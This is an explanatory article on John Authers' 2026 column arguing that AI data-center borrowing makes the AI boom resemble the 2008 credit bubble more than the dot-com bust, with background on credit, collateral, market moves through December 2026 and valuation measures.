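# John Authers' August 2026 comparison of the AI boom to the 2008 credit bubble

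## The column, and the two crashes it compares

At the end of July 2026, John Authers, a markets columnist at Bloomberg, wrote that investors in artificial intelligence (AI) had begun to worry that the AI boom resembled the credit bubble that ended in the 2008 financial crisis. Until then, most had compared it with the dot-com bubble, the run-up in internet shares that burst in 2000. Authers saw the credit bubble as a closer match because AI companies were now borrowing heavily to build data centers, which house the computer chips that run AI models. He thought 2008 was the better guide to what could go wrong, though he did not predict a full repeat.

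The column covers July's markets. Advisor Perspectives, a website for financial advisers, ran it on 31 July with a credit to Bloomberg News. BizNews, a South African news site, ran it on 2 August under its own headline about a "dangerous parallel" with 2008.

Others drew similar comparisons. In March, policy researchers at Vanderbilt University urged Congress in *After the AI Crash* (2026) to prepare reforms in advance, because an AI crash could look more like 2008 than like the dot-com bust. In November, the European Central Bank found parallels with both the dot-com and subprime bubbles, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

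Authers is British and spent almost three decades at the *Financial Times*, where he ran the Lex column and later became chief markets commentator, before he moved to Bloomberg in 2018. His book *The Fearful Rise of Markets* (2010) is about bubbles and about crashes that hit many markets at once. *Why the FT didn't report on a bank run a decade ago* (Roush, 2018) describes how Authers visited his Citibank branch during the 2008 crisis and found it full of worried Wall Street employees who, like him, had come to bring more of their money under government deposit insurance. He kept the story out of print for ten years. According to the public radio station WSIU, he was afraid that it would set off a real run on the banks.

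His view of AI had been calmer the autumn before. In *Assume AI Bubble. What Difference Would It Make?*, Authers (2025) already assumed that AI was in some kind of bubble, but argued that canals, railroads, cars and the internet had all begun with bubbles that burst. By July 2026 he still believed that about share bubbles, but had become less sure that AI was only a share bubble.

### The market in July 2026

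Shares in AI companies had been falling, on and off, for weeks. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *AI stocks resume their drops and drag markets lower worldwide* (2026) reported on 7 July that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, had fallen 0.7%. The worst day was Thursday 23 July, after Alphabet (Google's owner) and the carmaker Tesla published their quarterly results. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7%, Tesla's fell 14.5%, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavily weighted towards technology companies, fell 2.2%. Revell (2026), in *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*, put the day's loss for the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) at $787 billion, their biggest one-day drop in more than a year.

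Alphabet's shares fell even though its revenue was up 24% on the year before, and revenue at Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, was up 82%. Nordqvist (2026), in *Alphabet and Tesla AI spending worries shake tech stocks*, traced the fall to the cost of the data centers, servers and chips needed to meet growing demand.

At its July low, the sell-off was still small by the standards of a crash. *Imagine* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, showed Bloomberg's index of the seven companies 12.2% below its 29 May peak. Investors also had worries besides AI. Revell mentions uncertainty over the war with Iran, and the asset manager Janus Henderson (2026) reported that the price of oil rose more than 20% over the month. The market then rebounded on 30 July, the day before Advisor Perspectives carried the column. Grant (2026) noted that the S&P 500 gained 1.7%,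 enough to erase the previous day's losses, and that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chipmakers, gained 8%.

The column is about how nervous lenders are, and as a group they had barely reacted. Janus Henderson called the July increase in the extra interest that companies pay over governments "modest". But that increase is an average across corporate borrowers worldwide, and it could hide a lot of trouble at a few AI companies.

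### Shareholders and lenders

A company can raise money to build a data center by selling shares or by borrowing. Shareholders have no right to get their money back, but they own part of the company and so a part of its future earnings, with no upper limit. The company can borrow from a bank or by selling bonds. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) describes a bond as an IOU in which investors hand over cash now and the company promises to return it later, with interest along the way.

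This gives shareholders and lenders different reasons to be afraid. A shareholder who backs ten companies can lose everything on nine of them and still come out ahead if the tenth grows twentyfold, so the most important question for shareholders is how large future profits might be. A lender can at best receive what the contract specifies, and for that the borrower needs cash on the day the payment falls due. Large profits expected in 2035 don't help with an interest payment in 2027 unless somebody is willing to lend against them.

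Lenders also care about collateral, meaning an asset that they may take if the borrower fails to pay. A small calculation shows how much it can matter. Suppose a company wants $100 for one year and offers 6% interest, while a safe government bond pays 4%. The lender gives up a certain $104 for $106 if all goes well, or for some smaller sum R if the company defaults. With a probability of default p, the loan matches the government bond on average when

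106 × (1 − p) + R × p = 104, which gives p = 2 / (106 − R).

If the lender can recover only $40 after a default, the loan is worth making as long as the chance of default stays below about 3%. If the lender can seize a building and sell it for $80, the limit rises to almost 8%. So a borrower with good collateral can get money on terms that its business alone would not justify. The danger is that the $80 is a guess, which lenders usually make in good times, about what buyers would pay in bad times.

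*Hyperscalers* are the cloud and internet companies that build data centers on a huge scale. Authers lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and treats the software company Oracle as a newcomer trying to join them, though many analysts already include it. What these companies spend on buildings, chips and power equipment is *capital expenditure*, or capex. *Operating cash flow* is the cash that the business brings in over a period before that spending, and *free cash flow* is what remains after it. A company that has an operating cash flow of $50 billion and spends $55 billion on data centers has a free cash flow of minus $5 billion, and must get the difference from its savings, new shareholders or lenders.

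The same company can report a large profit for the same year, because accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years they expect the company to use it. If the $55 billion of equipment lasts five years, it reduces each year's profit by $11 billion, but the company pays the full $55 billion at the start. Profit and free cash flow therefore diverge whenever a company builds quickly, and lenders look first at free cash flow.

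A *credit default swap* (CDS) is a contract that works like insurance on a borrower. The buyer pays a yearly price, and the seller covers the loss if the named company defaults. Traders quote the price in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so at 100 basis points it costs $100,000 a year to insure $10 million of debt. The buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt, so someone who expects a company to get into trouble can buy the insurance to sell later at a higher price.

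A *special purpose vehicle* is a separate company that exists to own one asset and borrow against it. A hyperscaler that wants a data center can have such a vehicle borrow the money and own the building, and then rent the building from it. The debt belongs to the vehicle and often does not appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet, although the hyperscaler still has to pay the rent. Vitaliy Katsenelson, the fund manager whom Authers quotes first, complains in Investor.fm's *Today's Market = 1999 Capex + 2008 Credit* that opaque vehicles like these also "broke the last cycle." Lichtenberg reports that the European Central Bank counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the books of the big technology companies. That figure gives an idea of how much a balance sheet can leave out, but it is not a count of hidden debt, because a commitment can be a signed lease rather than a loan.

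### The dot-com crash

Between the start of 1995 and March 2000, the Nasdaq Composite rose more than sixfold. Investors were sure the internet would change commerce, and companies that had never made a profit, some without any revenue, sold shares to the public. The people whose job was to scrutinize these companies had little reason to object. In *Is 2026 going to turn out like 1999?*, the technology journalist Rory Cellan-Jones recalls bank analysts whose long reports on internet companies always seemed to end in advice to buy, while colleagues elsewhere in the bank were courting those companies as clients.

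Share prices began to fall in the spring of 2000, and by October 2002 the Nasdaq had lost 78%. Pets.com, which sold pet supplies online, went out of business. Amazon survived a 94% fall in its share price. The damage took a while to reach the wider economy. According to Econbrowser, share prices peaked at the end of the first quarter of 2000, but business investment didn't peak until the fourth.

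Shareholders took most of the losses, which is why people class this crash as a share bubble, but lenders also lost a lot of money, though the banking system held up. Besides internet retailers, the crash hit telephone and network companies that had borrowed to lay far more fiber-optic cable than anyone then needed. Bloomberg Businessweek (2025) puts the cost of the crash in that industry at $500 billion. WorldCom, one of the largest of these companies, went bankrupt in July 2002 owing about $41 billion. Katsenelson originally compared AI to this telecom bust, which, like the data centers, involved expensive infrastructure and heavy borrowing.

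### The crisis of 2008

The next bubble was in American housing. Average house prices more than doubled between 1997 and 2006. Lenders gave mortgages to people who could repay only if prices kept rising, and banks bundled the loans into mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds paid from the borrowers' monthly installments. Banks, funds and insurers around the world bought these bonds, often with borrowed money.

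When prices turned, homeowners defaulted in growing numbers and the bonds lost value. The financial writer Philip Coggan, in *More bubble signs*, describes what tends to follow in any boom that runs on debt: investors have to sell their assets to repay what they owe, the sales push prices down, and the lower prices make the trouble worse. (How far the structure of the mortgage bonds magnified the losses is a matter of dispute, and it bears directly on AI debt.)

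On 15 September 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy and a rival took over Merrill Lynch. Within hours the government had to rescue AIG, an insurer that had sold vast amounts of default swaps on mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the official American inquiry, dates "the worst market disruption in postwar American history" from that day. Creditors could not tell which other institutions were close to failure, so they pulled their money out of all of them. John Mack, who ran Morgan Stanley, told the commission that his bank had suffered a classic run. This was the panic Authers saw while queuing at Citibank.

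The losses went far beyond Wall Street. Gizmodo says Americans lost more than $10 trillion in wealth in 2008 alone. An opinion piece on Common Dreams says about 10 million Americans lost their homes, a figure at the high end of the estimates.

The two episodes compare as follows in the United States. The recession dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that decides when American recessions begin and end.

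| | After the dot-com bubble | After the housing bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 from peak to trough | 49% | 57% |
| House prices | kept rising | fell about 27% |
| Recession | March to November 2001 | December 2007 to June 2009 |
| Fall in economic output | about 0.3% | about 4% |
| Unemployment rate | from 4.3% to a peak of 6.3% in 2003 | from 5% to a peak of 10% in 2009 |

Stocks fell by nearly the same amount in both crashes, but output fell more than ten times as far in the second. Interest rates do not explain the gap, because the US Federal Reserve cut its main rate by more than five percentage points both times. The likelier explanation is who bore the losses. After 2000, they fell mainly on people who owned shares outright, who became poorer but had no debt on those shares to repay. After 2007, they fell on banks that relied on borrowed money and stopped lending when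 it was withdrawn.

Two crashes are weak evidence for a general rule, and the amount of debt also mattered. American households owed more than $10 trillion on their homes in 2008, so even a small proportion of bad loans exceeded the entire cost of the telecom bust.

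## Authers' case that 2008 is the closer parallel

Authers first explains why investors had found the dot-com comparison comforting. When a share bubble bursts, he argues, people lose "wealth that only ever existed on paper", while the new technology survives and keeps spreading. The recession after 2000 was one of the mildest in memory, and the internet went on to change society and make many people rich. An investor who thought AI would follow the same course could expect a few bad years in the stock market but several good decades for the technology.

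AI shares also looked less inflated than dot-com shares had. Nvidia and the boom's other suppliers were earning enormous profits, and according to the text in Advisor Perspectives, shares in Microsoft and Apple were much cheaper than in 1999. Authers was still weighing share prices in the spring. In *Is Polaroid coming for today's stock market?*, a newsletter of 14 May, Authers (2026) went back to the Nifty Fifty, a group of big American growth companies whose shares soared in the early 1970s and then crashed. Polaroid, which at its peak controlled nearly two-thirds of the instant-camera market, traded at more than 90 times its yearly earnings, and other companies in the group reached similar multiples, higher than any in the AI rally. Such a comparison helps shareholders decide whether a price is too high, but it is little help in judging whether a company can pay its debts, which was Authers'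 concern eleven weeks later.

The dot-com crash hurt lenders more than Authers' account suggests. QOSHE's *Google, Meta and the AI 'hyperscalers' are on a $1 trillion borrowing binge* (2026) says that Global Crossing and other cable builders went under, as WorldCom did. The Globe and Mail's *Why the bursting of the AI bubble would be a much more worrisome event than many people think* compares AI to that broadband boom and to the American railroads of the 1850s, and says that bond investors as well as shareholders lost money on both. So two of Authers' own examples of harmless bubbles, railroads and the internet, were financed with a good deal of debt. This makes his contrast between 1999 and 2008 less clear, but it also makes the technology's prospects look a little better than they would in a pure credit bubble, because other companies could still use the cables after creditors had lost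 heavily on them.

The dot-com crash was also harder on the economy than the word "mild" implies. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares economic growth in the year after each of six investment booms in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States with average growth during that boom. On average, growth slowed by more than one percentage point, and the largest slowdown came after the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to the economy. American growth fell from about 4% a year in the late 1990s to about 1% in 2001, but the economy didn't shrink much. The six booms don't include the housing boom of the 2000s, so the comparison doesn't show that the dot-com crash was worse than 2008, but it does mean that a crash confined mostly to shares could still hurt the economy.

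### Whether credit makes a bubble more harmful

Authers then argues that credit bubbles do far more damage, because they end in losses, forced sales and bankruptcies. His only evidence is the two American episodes, but three economists have tested the idea on a much longer record.

Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor collected data on 17 advanced economies going back to 1870 for *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), which concluded that credit makes some bubbles more dangerous than others. They described the damage in *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (2016), a short letter for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They count an episode as a bubble if prices rise unusually far, to a degree expected less than a third of the time, and then fall by at least 15%. The rule works only in hindsight, and they explicitly warn against using it to forecast. The Magnificent Seven had fallen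 by less than 15% at their July low, so the AI boom would not have qualified as a bubble at that point.

To measure the harm, they tracked income per person for five years from the start of each recession. They sorted the recessions by whether a share or housing bubble had preceded them and whether credit had grown faster or slower than average during the preceding expansion. They left out everything from 2007 onward so that the Great Recession could not produce the result by itself.

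In an ordinary recession, income per person fell by about 1% in the first year, returned to its previous peak by the second, and was about 7% above it after five. In recessions that came with a share bubble, it fell by about 2% at first and was about 4% above the peak after five years. Housing bubbles led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries, and when credit had also grown quickly, income per person was still below its previous peak after five years.

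This strongly supports Authers on housing. The American experience after 2007, which the economists had kept out of the sample, also closely followed the average path for a housing bubble with rapid credit growth.

After share bubbles, fast credit growth made no statistically significant difference to the recovery, which complicates Authers' case. Jordà and colleagues suggest a reason. Most people need a mortgage to buy a home, but few savers borrow to buy shares. When house prices fall, families who owe more than their homes are worth cut their spending to pay down debt, which pushes prices and demand down further. A fall in share prices has much less of this effect. The research therefore supports the claim that credit does the most harm when the owners of an overpriced asset have borrowed against it, which is narrower than the claim that credit bubbles are worse.

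Housing bubbles are also rare. Of the 41 postwar recessions in the sample that coincided with a bubble, only 11 involved housing, and the other 30 involved shares alone. Some of the averages therefore rest on few cases, and a difference that is not statistically significant in a small sample may still be real. The economists also do not say that the bubbles caused the recessions, since share prices often fall because investors see a recession coming.

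AI is hard to place in these results. The boom has pushed up share prices, but companies rather than savers are doing much of the borrowing, and they are using it to build physical assets such as data centers, not to buy shares or houses. Jordà and colleagues chart bank lending, while AI companies raise much of their money from bond investors and from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. If banks have little at stake, these results may overstate the danger of AI debt. If the funds depend on banks for their own money, the difference is smaller.

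The closest precedent for companies overpaying for buildings may be Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s, which left the country's banks with bad loans for most of the following decade. Aldasoro and colleagues found that, relative to the economy, it was more than five times as large as the AI investment boom, which they put at about 1% of American output in mid-2025. The AI boom has grown since then. Morgan Stanley puts AI financing in 2026 at about $650 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's 2027 Fixed Income Outlook* (2026). That is roughly 2% of American output, still well below the Japanese boom's share, though financing is not the same as investment and some of the money will go abroad.

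FA Magazine (2025) cites Schularick and Taylor in asking whether speculation is mainly in shares or in credit. It adds that the housing bubble also differed in offering no promise of higher productivity. Data centers do offer that promise. AI may therefore resemble the railroads, combining credit, the more dangerous way to finance a boom, with a more useful kind of asset. A useful asset benefits the country that ends up with it, but the people who first lent against it can still lose their money.

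### Data centers in the place of houses

Authers links the AI boom to 2008 by writing, "For houses then, read data centers now." He argues that if companies build data centers and too few customers turn up, creditors will be in the same position as a bank when a homeowner can't pay the mortgage.

The comparison fits some AI borrowers much better than others. When a special purpose vehicle borrows to build a single data center, the lender depends on that building and its tenant, as a mortgage lender depends on one house and one family. When Microsoft or Alphabet sells an ordinary bond, the buyer usually has no claim on any particular building. The company repays the bond from all its businesses, including advertising, software and others unrelated to AI. An empty data center would be a bad investment for Alphabet, but it would not by itself stop the company from repaying its bonds.

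Collateral is also less common in AI lending than the comparison with mortgages suggests. Aldasoro and colleagues found that 46% of private credit loans to AI-related companies were backed by collateral, compared with 48% of loans to other companies. In more than half of the AI-related loans, the lender has no building or chip to seize, so repayment depends mainly on whether the borrower's business survives. Where lenders do rely on data centers as collateral, their protection depends heavily on what the buildings and chips would fetch in a forced sale.

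In 2006, people bought homes in the belief that prices would keep rising. To explain why AI companies would build too much, Authers cites Viktor Shvets of the Australian bank Macquarie, who says that the companies fear falling behind far more than they fear overinvesting and earning less in the long run. Several of them still have a chance to lead the industry, so none wants to be the one that cuts back. Shvets calls this "as good a recipe for a bubble as any."

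An invented example shows how careful companies can end up here. Suppose two rivals compete for a market that will bring in $200 billion over the life of their equipment. Each can spend $40 billion or $100 billion on data centers. If they spend the same amount, they split the market equally. If one spends more, it takes $180 billion and leaves $20 billion for the other. The first company's profit in each case, in billions of dollars, is:

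| | Rival spends $40 billion | Rival spends $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends $40 billion | 60 | −20 |
| Company spends $100 billion | 80 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains $20 billion by choosing the larger budget. The rival faces the same choice, so both spend $100 billion and earn nothing, although each would have made $60 billion if both had held back. Neither company is foolish or carried away. If they borrowed for the extra data centers, their lenders now depend on two businesses that make no profit.

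The example assumes that the market stays the same size however much the companies build. If more computing power brings in more customers, which is what the companies expect, both can spend $100 billion and do well. Whether Shvets is describing a bubble or just hard competition depends on how much demand grows.

### Why each new customer costs money

Fast-growing companies can often fund their growth from rising profits, but Authers thinks this is harder in AI than it was for the FANGs (Facebook, Amazon, Netflix and Google). A decade ago, investors loved these companies because they dominated their online markets and needed very little capital to grow. Rob Almeida, chief investment strategist at the asset manager MFS, points out that almost all the revenue from a new Netflix account is profit, because an extra viewer costs the company almost nothing. With AI, by contrast, "every query generates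 costs" because it uses electricity, memory and computing power.

Almeida is describing *operating leverage*, which means that profits grow faster than sales because most costs stay fixed. Leverage more commonly means borrowing, but not here. Suppose a streaming service and an AI service both have fixed costs of $800 million a year, and both charge $100 per customer. An extra customer costs the streaming service nothing but costs the AI service $60 in electricity and computing. The streaming service breaks even at 8 million customers. The AI service keeps $40 from each customer, so it needs 20 million. With 16 million customers, the streaming service makes $800 million and the AI service loses $160 million.

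Almeida is talking about the cost of serving one more customer, while "capital-light" describes how much a company has to spend on equipment before it serves anyone. The column conflates the two. A company with idle chips can answer another query for little more than the price of the electricity. Once all its chips are busy, it faces the large expense of buying more. This matters to lenders because it ties growth to borrowing. A successful AI service needs more chips and must find the cash for them before its new customers have paid. If demand disappoints, the company saves on electricity but still owes whatever it borrowed for the chips.

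Netflix is a less clear example than Almeida suggests. In the second half of the 2010s, it spent more cash than its business brought in and ran up roughly $15 billion of debt, largely to pay for films and series. An extra subscriber cost almost nothing, but the shows that attracted subscribers were expensive. Netflix's revenue later grew enough to support the debt. An AI company could do the same, although it would need to add more data center capacity than Netflix did to serve a growing audience.

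### What investors punish

Investors took a while to care about this. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers says that for about as long as people have talked about the Magnificent Seven, "all spending was good spending." He compares the mood to hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line that you miss every shot you don't take. But a shot in hockey costs almost nothing, he says, while a shot at dominating AI is very expensive and the target keeps moving.

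Authers sees this change as another sign that the dot-com comparison no longer fits. In the late 1990s, investors would mark a company down for reducing its losses, because smaller losses meant it was investing less in its future. Amazon went public in 1997 and didn't have a profitable year until 2003. In July 2026, by contrast, shareholders punished Alphabet for its spending despite excellent results, and treated Meta much the same way. Authers calls this "very much behavior from 2008 rather than 1999."

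That goes further than the evidence allows. The people who sold Alphabet and Meta in July were shareholders, and a company doesn't have to repay shareholders when they sell. In 2008, lenders refused to renew loans, and borrowers had to find the money within days. Shareholders also have other reasons to dislike heavy spending. Authers notes that Meta was putting money into data centers and chips that it might otherwise have shared with its investors, and a shareholder can object to that without worrying that Meta will default. The July sales are evidence that investors had started to read cash flow statements, and weaker evidence that they feared a credit crash.

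### The end of cheap debt

Authers' last point is about the cost of borrowing. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve kept interest rates low for a decade, then cut them again in the pandemic. It also bought bonds on a vast scale (quantitative easing), which pushed down the rates companies paid on long-term debt. David Roberts of the asset manager Nedgroup says all the hyperscalers "piled on cheap debt" in those years to buy rivals and expand. Now that rates are back at what Roberts calls the "old normal", borrowing to grow is more dangerous, and companies need revenue to satisfy bond investors.

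Roberts is right about the price of debt but mostly wrong about the companies' borrowing history. Aldasoro and colleagues compared total debt with total assets at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle and at other American companies outside finance. The five had long carried substantially less debt relative to their assets than the rest, because their businesses were profitable enough to pay for new investment. Roberts' account does fit Microsoft, which borrowed to buy LinkedIn in 2016, and Amazon, which borrowed to buy the grocery chain Whole Foods in 2017. But Meta did not sell its first bond until August 2022, when the Federal Reserve was already raising rates, so it can't have piled on cheap debt in the years Roberts has in mind.

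Reports from the bond market also describe a sudden change. Bloomberg's *Big Tech's Debt Binge Raises Risk in Race to Create an AI World* (2025) called the borrowing a break from recent history, when the companies had paid for their investments from large cash reserves. Ren's *An AI Bubble?* (2025) reports that the same five companies had raised $93 billion from bonds by early November of that year, more than in the previous three years combined. In March 2026, Amazon raised €14.5 billion in its first European bond sale, according to Bloomberg's *How Big Tech's AI Bets Are Fueling a Borrowing Boom* (2026).

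This both helps and hurts Authers' case. Companies that start with little debt can borrow a lot before they get into difficulty, which was not true of many homeowners in 2006. Payments on fixed-rate bonds also don't increase when rates rise, so the cheap debt from the 2010s is a small worry until it falls due. But the hyperscalers are doing most of their borrowing now, at higher rates. If they had borrowed heavily ten years ago, as Roberts says they did, they would have locked in lower rates.

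The low-debt finding is less reassuring than it looks. Aldasoro and colleagues weighted their average by company size, so Oracle, the smallest and most indebted of the five, barely affects it. The finding also covers only debt on the balance sheet. Advisor Perspectives' *Hidden Debt* (2026) cites an estimate by the business magazine Nikkei Asia that the five companies' off-balance-sheet obligations had grown about eightfold in four years, to $1.65 trillion. Even if many of these obligations turn out to be ordinary leases, they have grown so fast that a long record of caution is not enough reassurance.

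### Two qualifications

Authers writes that it would be "hyperbole" to claim that data centers could bring on a full repeat of 2008, which he uses as a "template for the risks we should monitor". He agrees with Katsenelson that falling house prices did not crash the economy on their own, and that losses reached the banks through the collapse of mortgage-backed securities. AI debts would need a comparable route into the banking system to cause a similar crash, and Authers doesn't say he has found one.

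The column is therefore best read as advice on what to watch. Authers puts default swaps first and singles out Oracle's as alarming. He also cites Jitesh Kumar, a credit strategist at the French bank Société Générale, who calculated that the average hyperscaler, once much less likely to default than a typical investment-grade company (rated BBB- or higher), had become more likely to default. Authers' next indicators are interest rates on new debt, free cash flow, and whether AI revenue keeps growing. He calls that revenue "spectacular" so far and thinks it has kept lenders calm.

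Authers gives no date for a crisis, no probability, and no level at which any of these measures should cause panic, so a quiet 2027 would not prove him wrong. His argument would look weak if AI shares collapsed while nearly every lender was repaid, because 1999 would then have been the closer parallel.

His other qualification is more hopeful. Authers thinks it is "healthy" that credit investors, who have 2008 in mind, now restrain the spending, rather than shareholders, who take comfort from 1999. The Swiss bank UBS similarly argues in *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding* that as lenders demand more interest for the risk, managers have a reason to stop borrowing before they overdo it.

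This restraint may not have been strong. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit lenders were charging AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 for other companies. Either lenders did not think AI was especially risky, or they were not charging for the risk. The race that Shvets describes also makes companies less sensitive to interest rates. In the invented example above, each company gained $20 billion by spending an extra $60 billion. If it borrows the $60 billion for five years and the interest rate rises by two percentage points, it pays $6 billion more in interest and still gains $14 billion. The rate would have to rise by almost seven points before the company was better off not spending the money.

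It is unclear whether Authers has changed his mind since July, but borrowing costs have risen. According to Blakeley, the safest data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of 2026 and nearly 7% by mid-November. Analysts at the big investment banks warned that companies would find such bonds much harder to sell as yields approached 8%, and the heads of one large credit fund told their investors that the industry might have become "too complacent" about its access to unlimited debt. Some of the increase came from investors expecting the Federal Reserve to keep raising rates, which makes borrowing more expensive for everyone, not just AI companies.

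Forecasters still expected borrowing to grow despite higher rates. According to 24/7 Wall St., Morgan Stanley expected in early December that AI financing would grow roughly 45%, from about $650 billion in 2026 to about $940 billion in 2027. The bank also expected more of the money to come from deals backed by chips. If that is right, lenders are asking for better collateral as well as more interest, and the comparison between data centers and houses will apply to a larger share of AI debt than it did in July.

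Authers welcomes lenders who ask for more interest, but he also explains that in 2008 rising default risk led lenders to do the same, which set off a vicious cycle and cut companies off from funding. He doesn't address this tension. Lenders' caution can slow a boom or end it, depending largely on when it comes. A company that still has plenty of cash can respond to a higher rate by postponing its next data center, but one with half-finished buildings and a large repayment due next month has to borrow at whatever rate it can get, if anyone will lend to it.

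## The case for judging the boom by share prices

When Authers wrote his column, many professional investors still saw AI mainly as a danger to shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-August that fund managers surveyed by Bank of America had named an "AI equity bubble" as the top *tail risk*, an unlikely event that would do a lot of damage. For these investors, the main question is whether AI shares cost more than the companies' future profits can justify. Debt matters to them mostly because interest payments reduce profits.

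Investors who think this way still disagree about whether AI shares are too expensive, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing the same prices with different years' profits.

### How to compare a price with profits

The *price-earnings ratio* (P/E) is the price of a share divided by the company's yearly profit per share. Suppose a share costs $120 and the company earned $6 per share last year. Its P/E is 20, so a buyer pays $20 for each dollar of yearly profit. If analysts expect the company to earn $8 per share next year, its *forward* P/E is 15. If its inflation-adjusted profit averaged $3 per share over the past ten years, its *cyclically adjusted* P/E, or CAPE, is 40.

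The share is cheap if profit is on its way to $8, and very expensive if last year was a fluke and profit is about to drop back to $3. The economist Robert Shiller popularized CAPE because a single year's profit can be badly misleading. In the spring of 2009, the recession had wiped out so much profit that the ordinary P/E of the S&P 500 exceeded 100, although shares were cheaper than they had been for years. Averaging profits over ten years smooths out such years, but when profits have risen for good, the average takes years to catch up.

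By this measure, American shares in 2026 were almost as expensive as they have ever been. Multpl, a website that tracks the ratio using Shiller's data, put the CAPE of the S&P 500 at 41.4 on 12 June, compared with a long-run average of 17.4 and a record of 44.2 in December 1999. The ratio has fallen slightly since then. Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026) gives 40.3 for early September. *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), published by The Culled Criterion, a news site that uses AI to help write its articles, gives about 39 for 7 November, after a month of falling prices.

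CAPE is a poor guide to when prices will fall. It has been above its long-run average for most of the past 35 years, so an investor who waited for it to return to normal would have missed most of the market's gains. Leger, writing for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, finds that valuations have limited power to predict returns over the next one to five years, but he thinks they matter a great deal over longer periods. His model predicts that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year before inflation over the next 16 years. At that rate, $100 would grow to about $123, which would buy about 10% less than $100 does today if inflation were 2% a year. George Athanassakos, a finance professor, told The Globe and Mail that an AI bubble was "definitely in the works", but he also warned that the timing was hard to get right.

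The forward P/E suggests almost the opposite. 24/7 Wall St. put it at 17.7 on 5 November, its lowest in three years and below its ten-year average of 19.1. Analysts had raised their profit estimates by 34% during the year while share prices had risen only 7%, which cut the ratio by a fifth. The case for calling the market cheap therefore depends on trusting the analysts, and those who don't can point to CAPE.

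### AI shares from July to December

AI shares recovered after their July sell-off, then fell much further. The Nasdaq Composite peaked on 6 October and had lost 8% by the start of November, when the economist Laurence Kotlikoff told readers it was fine to panic in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff, 2026). Another steep fall followed the midterm elections that week. *US MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed the drop to fears of a political backlash against data centers after the Democrats swept Congress.

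Later in November, Jensen Huang left his job as Nvidia's chief executive but soon returned, and the company's shares rose 31% in a day. Two days later, on 25 November, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, was at one point 20% below its October record. 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, put the loss at more than $8.5 trillion. Six chip companies accounted for over 60% of the fall, and Nvidia alone for about 23%. On 24 November, shares in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and had recently gone public, had dropped below their offer price of $83.

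Even so, Yardeni (2026) reported in *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD* that the S&P 500 gained 5.6% that week, its best since April 2025. The next week's gains had mostly disappeared by Friday 4 December, when the index fell 1.5% to 7,297 and Nvidia fell 7.8%. In the following *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD*, Yardeni (2026) mentions two pieces of bad news that day. Nvidia would reportedly miss the deadline for its quarterly accounts, and OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter.

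Investors were mostly selling AI shares rather than shares in general. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell that Friday, while CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, was down 12% an hour before the close. Some of the selling had little to do with whether AI shares were overpriced. The article also reports that Huang was under scrutiny because some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had ended up in China.

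A 20% fall is more than the 15% that Jordà and colleagues require to call an episode a bubble, though they apply their rule to whole national markets. It is much smaller than the 78% that the Nasdaq Composite lost after 2000. On 25 November, the Nasdaq 100 was 0.6% lower than at the start of the year. But the dot-com crash took two and a half years, and the economist Paul Krugman points out that its first stage was roughly as large as the AI sell-off so far. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) is fairly confident that AI is a bubble, though less so than he was about housing 20 years ago.

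### Why prices may be too high

One way to judge a share price is to work out how fast profits would have to grow to justify it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, did this in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), published in June, for the 30 largest companies in the S&P 500 and for large companies in Europe and Japan. Their share prices implied profit growth well above what such companies had recently achieved, and often above even the rapid growth that some technology companies had managed in their short histories. Such growth would become increasingly hard to sustain, because a company that already has most of a market can't keep gaining share.

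Such prices can require very fast profit growth. Baker, in *The Magnificent Collapse of the Stock and Crypto Bubbles*, tests the Magnificent Seven by assuming that investors want prices to rise 7% a year above inflation, and that by 2030 the companies will trade at 20 times their earnings, which he considers high for mature businesses. On these assumptions, the price of a company that trades at 30 times its earnings in 2026 would rise 31% in four years. For that price to be only 20 times earnings, profits would have to almost double, growing about 18% a year after inflation. If profits grew 10% a year instead, they would rise 46% over the four years, and at 20 times earnings the share would be worth slightly less than in 2026.

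The BIS also found that the extra return investors could expect from the largest American shares had shrunk since the pandemic, relative to how much the prices moved, and took this as a sign of complacency about risk. Two well-known investors had reached similar conclusions from prices. Tully (2026) reported in May that Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before 2008, compared the market to the last months of the dot-com bubble, while Paul Tudor Jones was reminded of 1999, when prices still had some way to rise.

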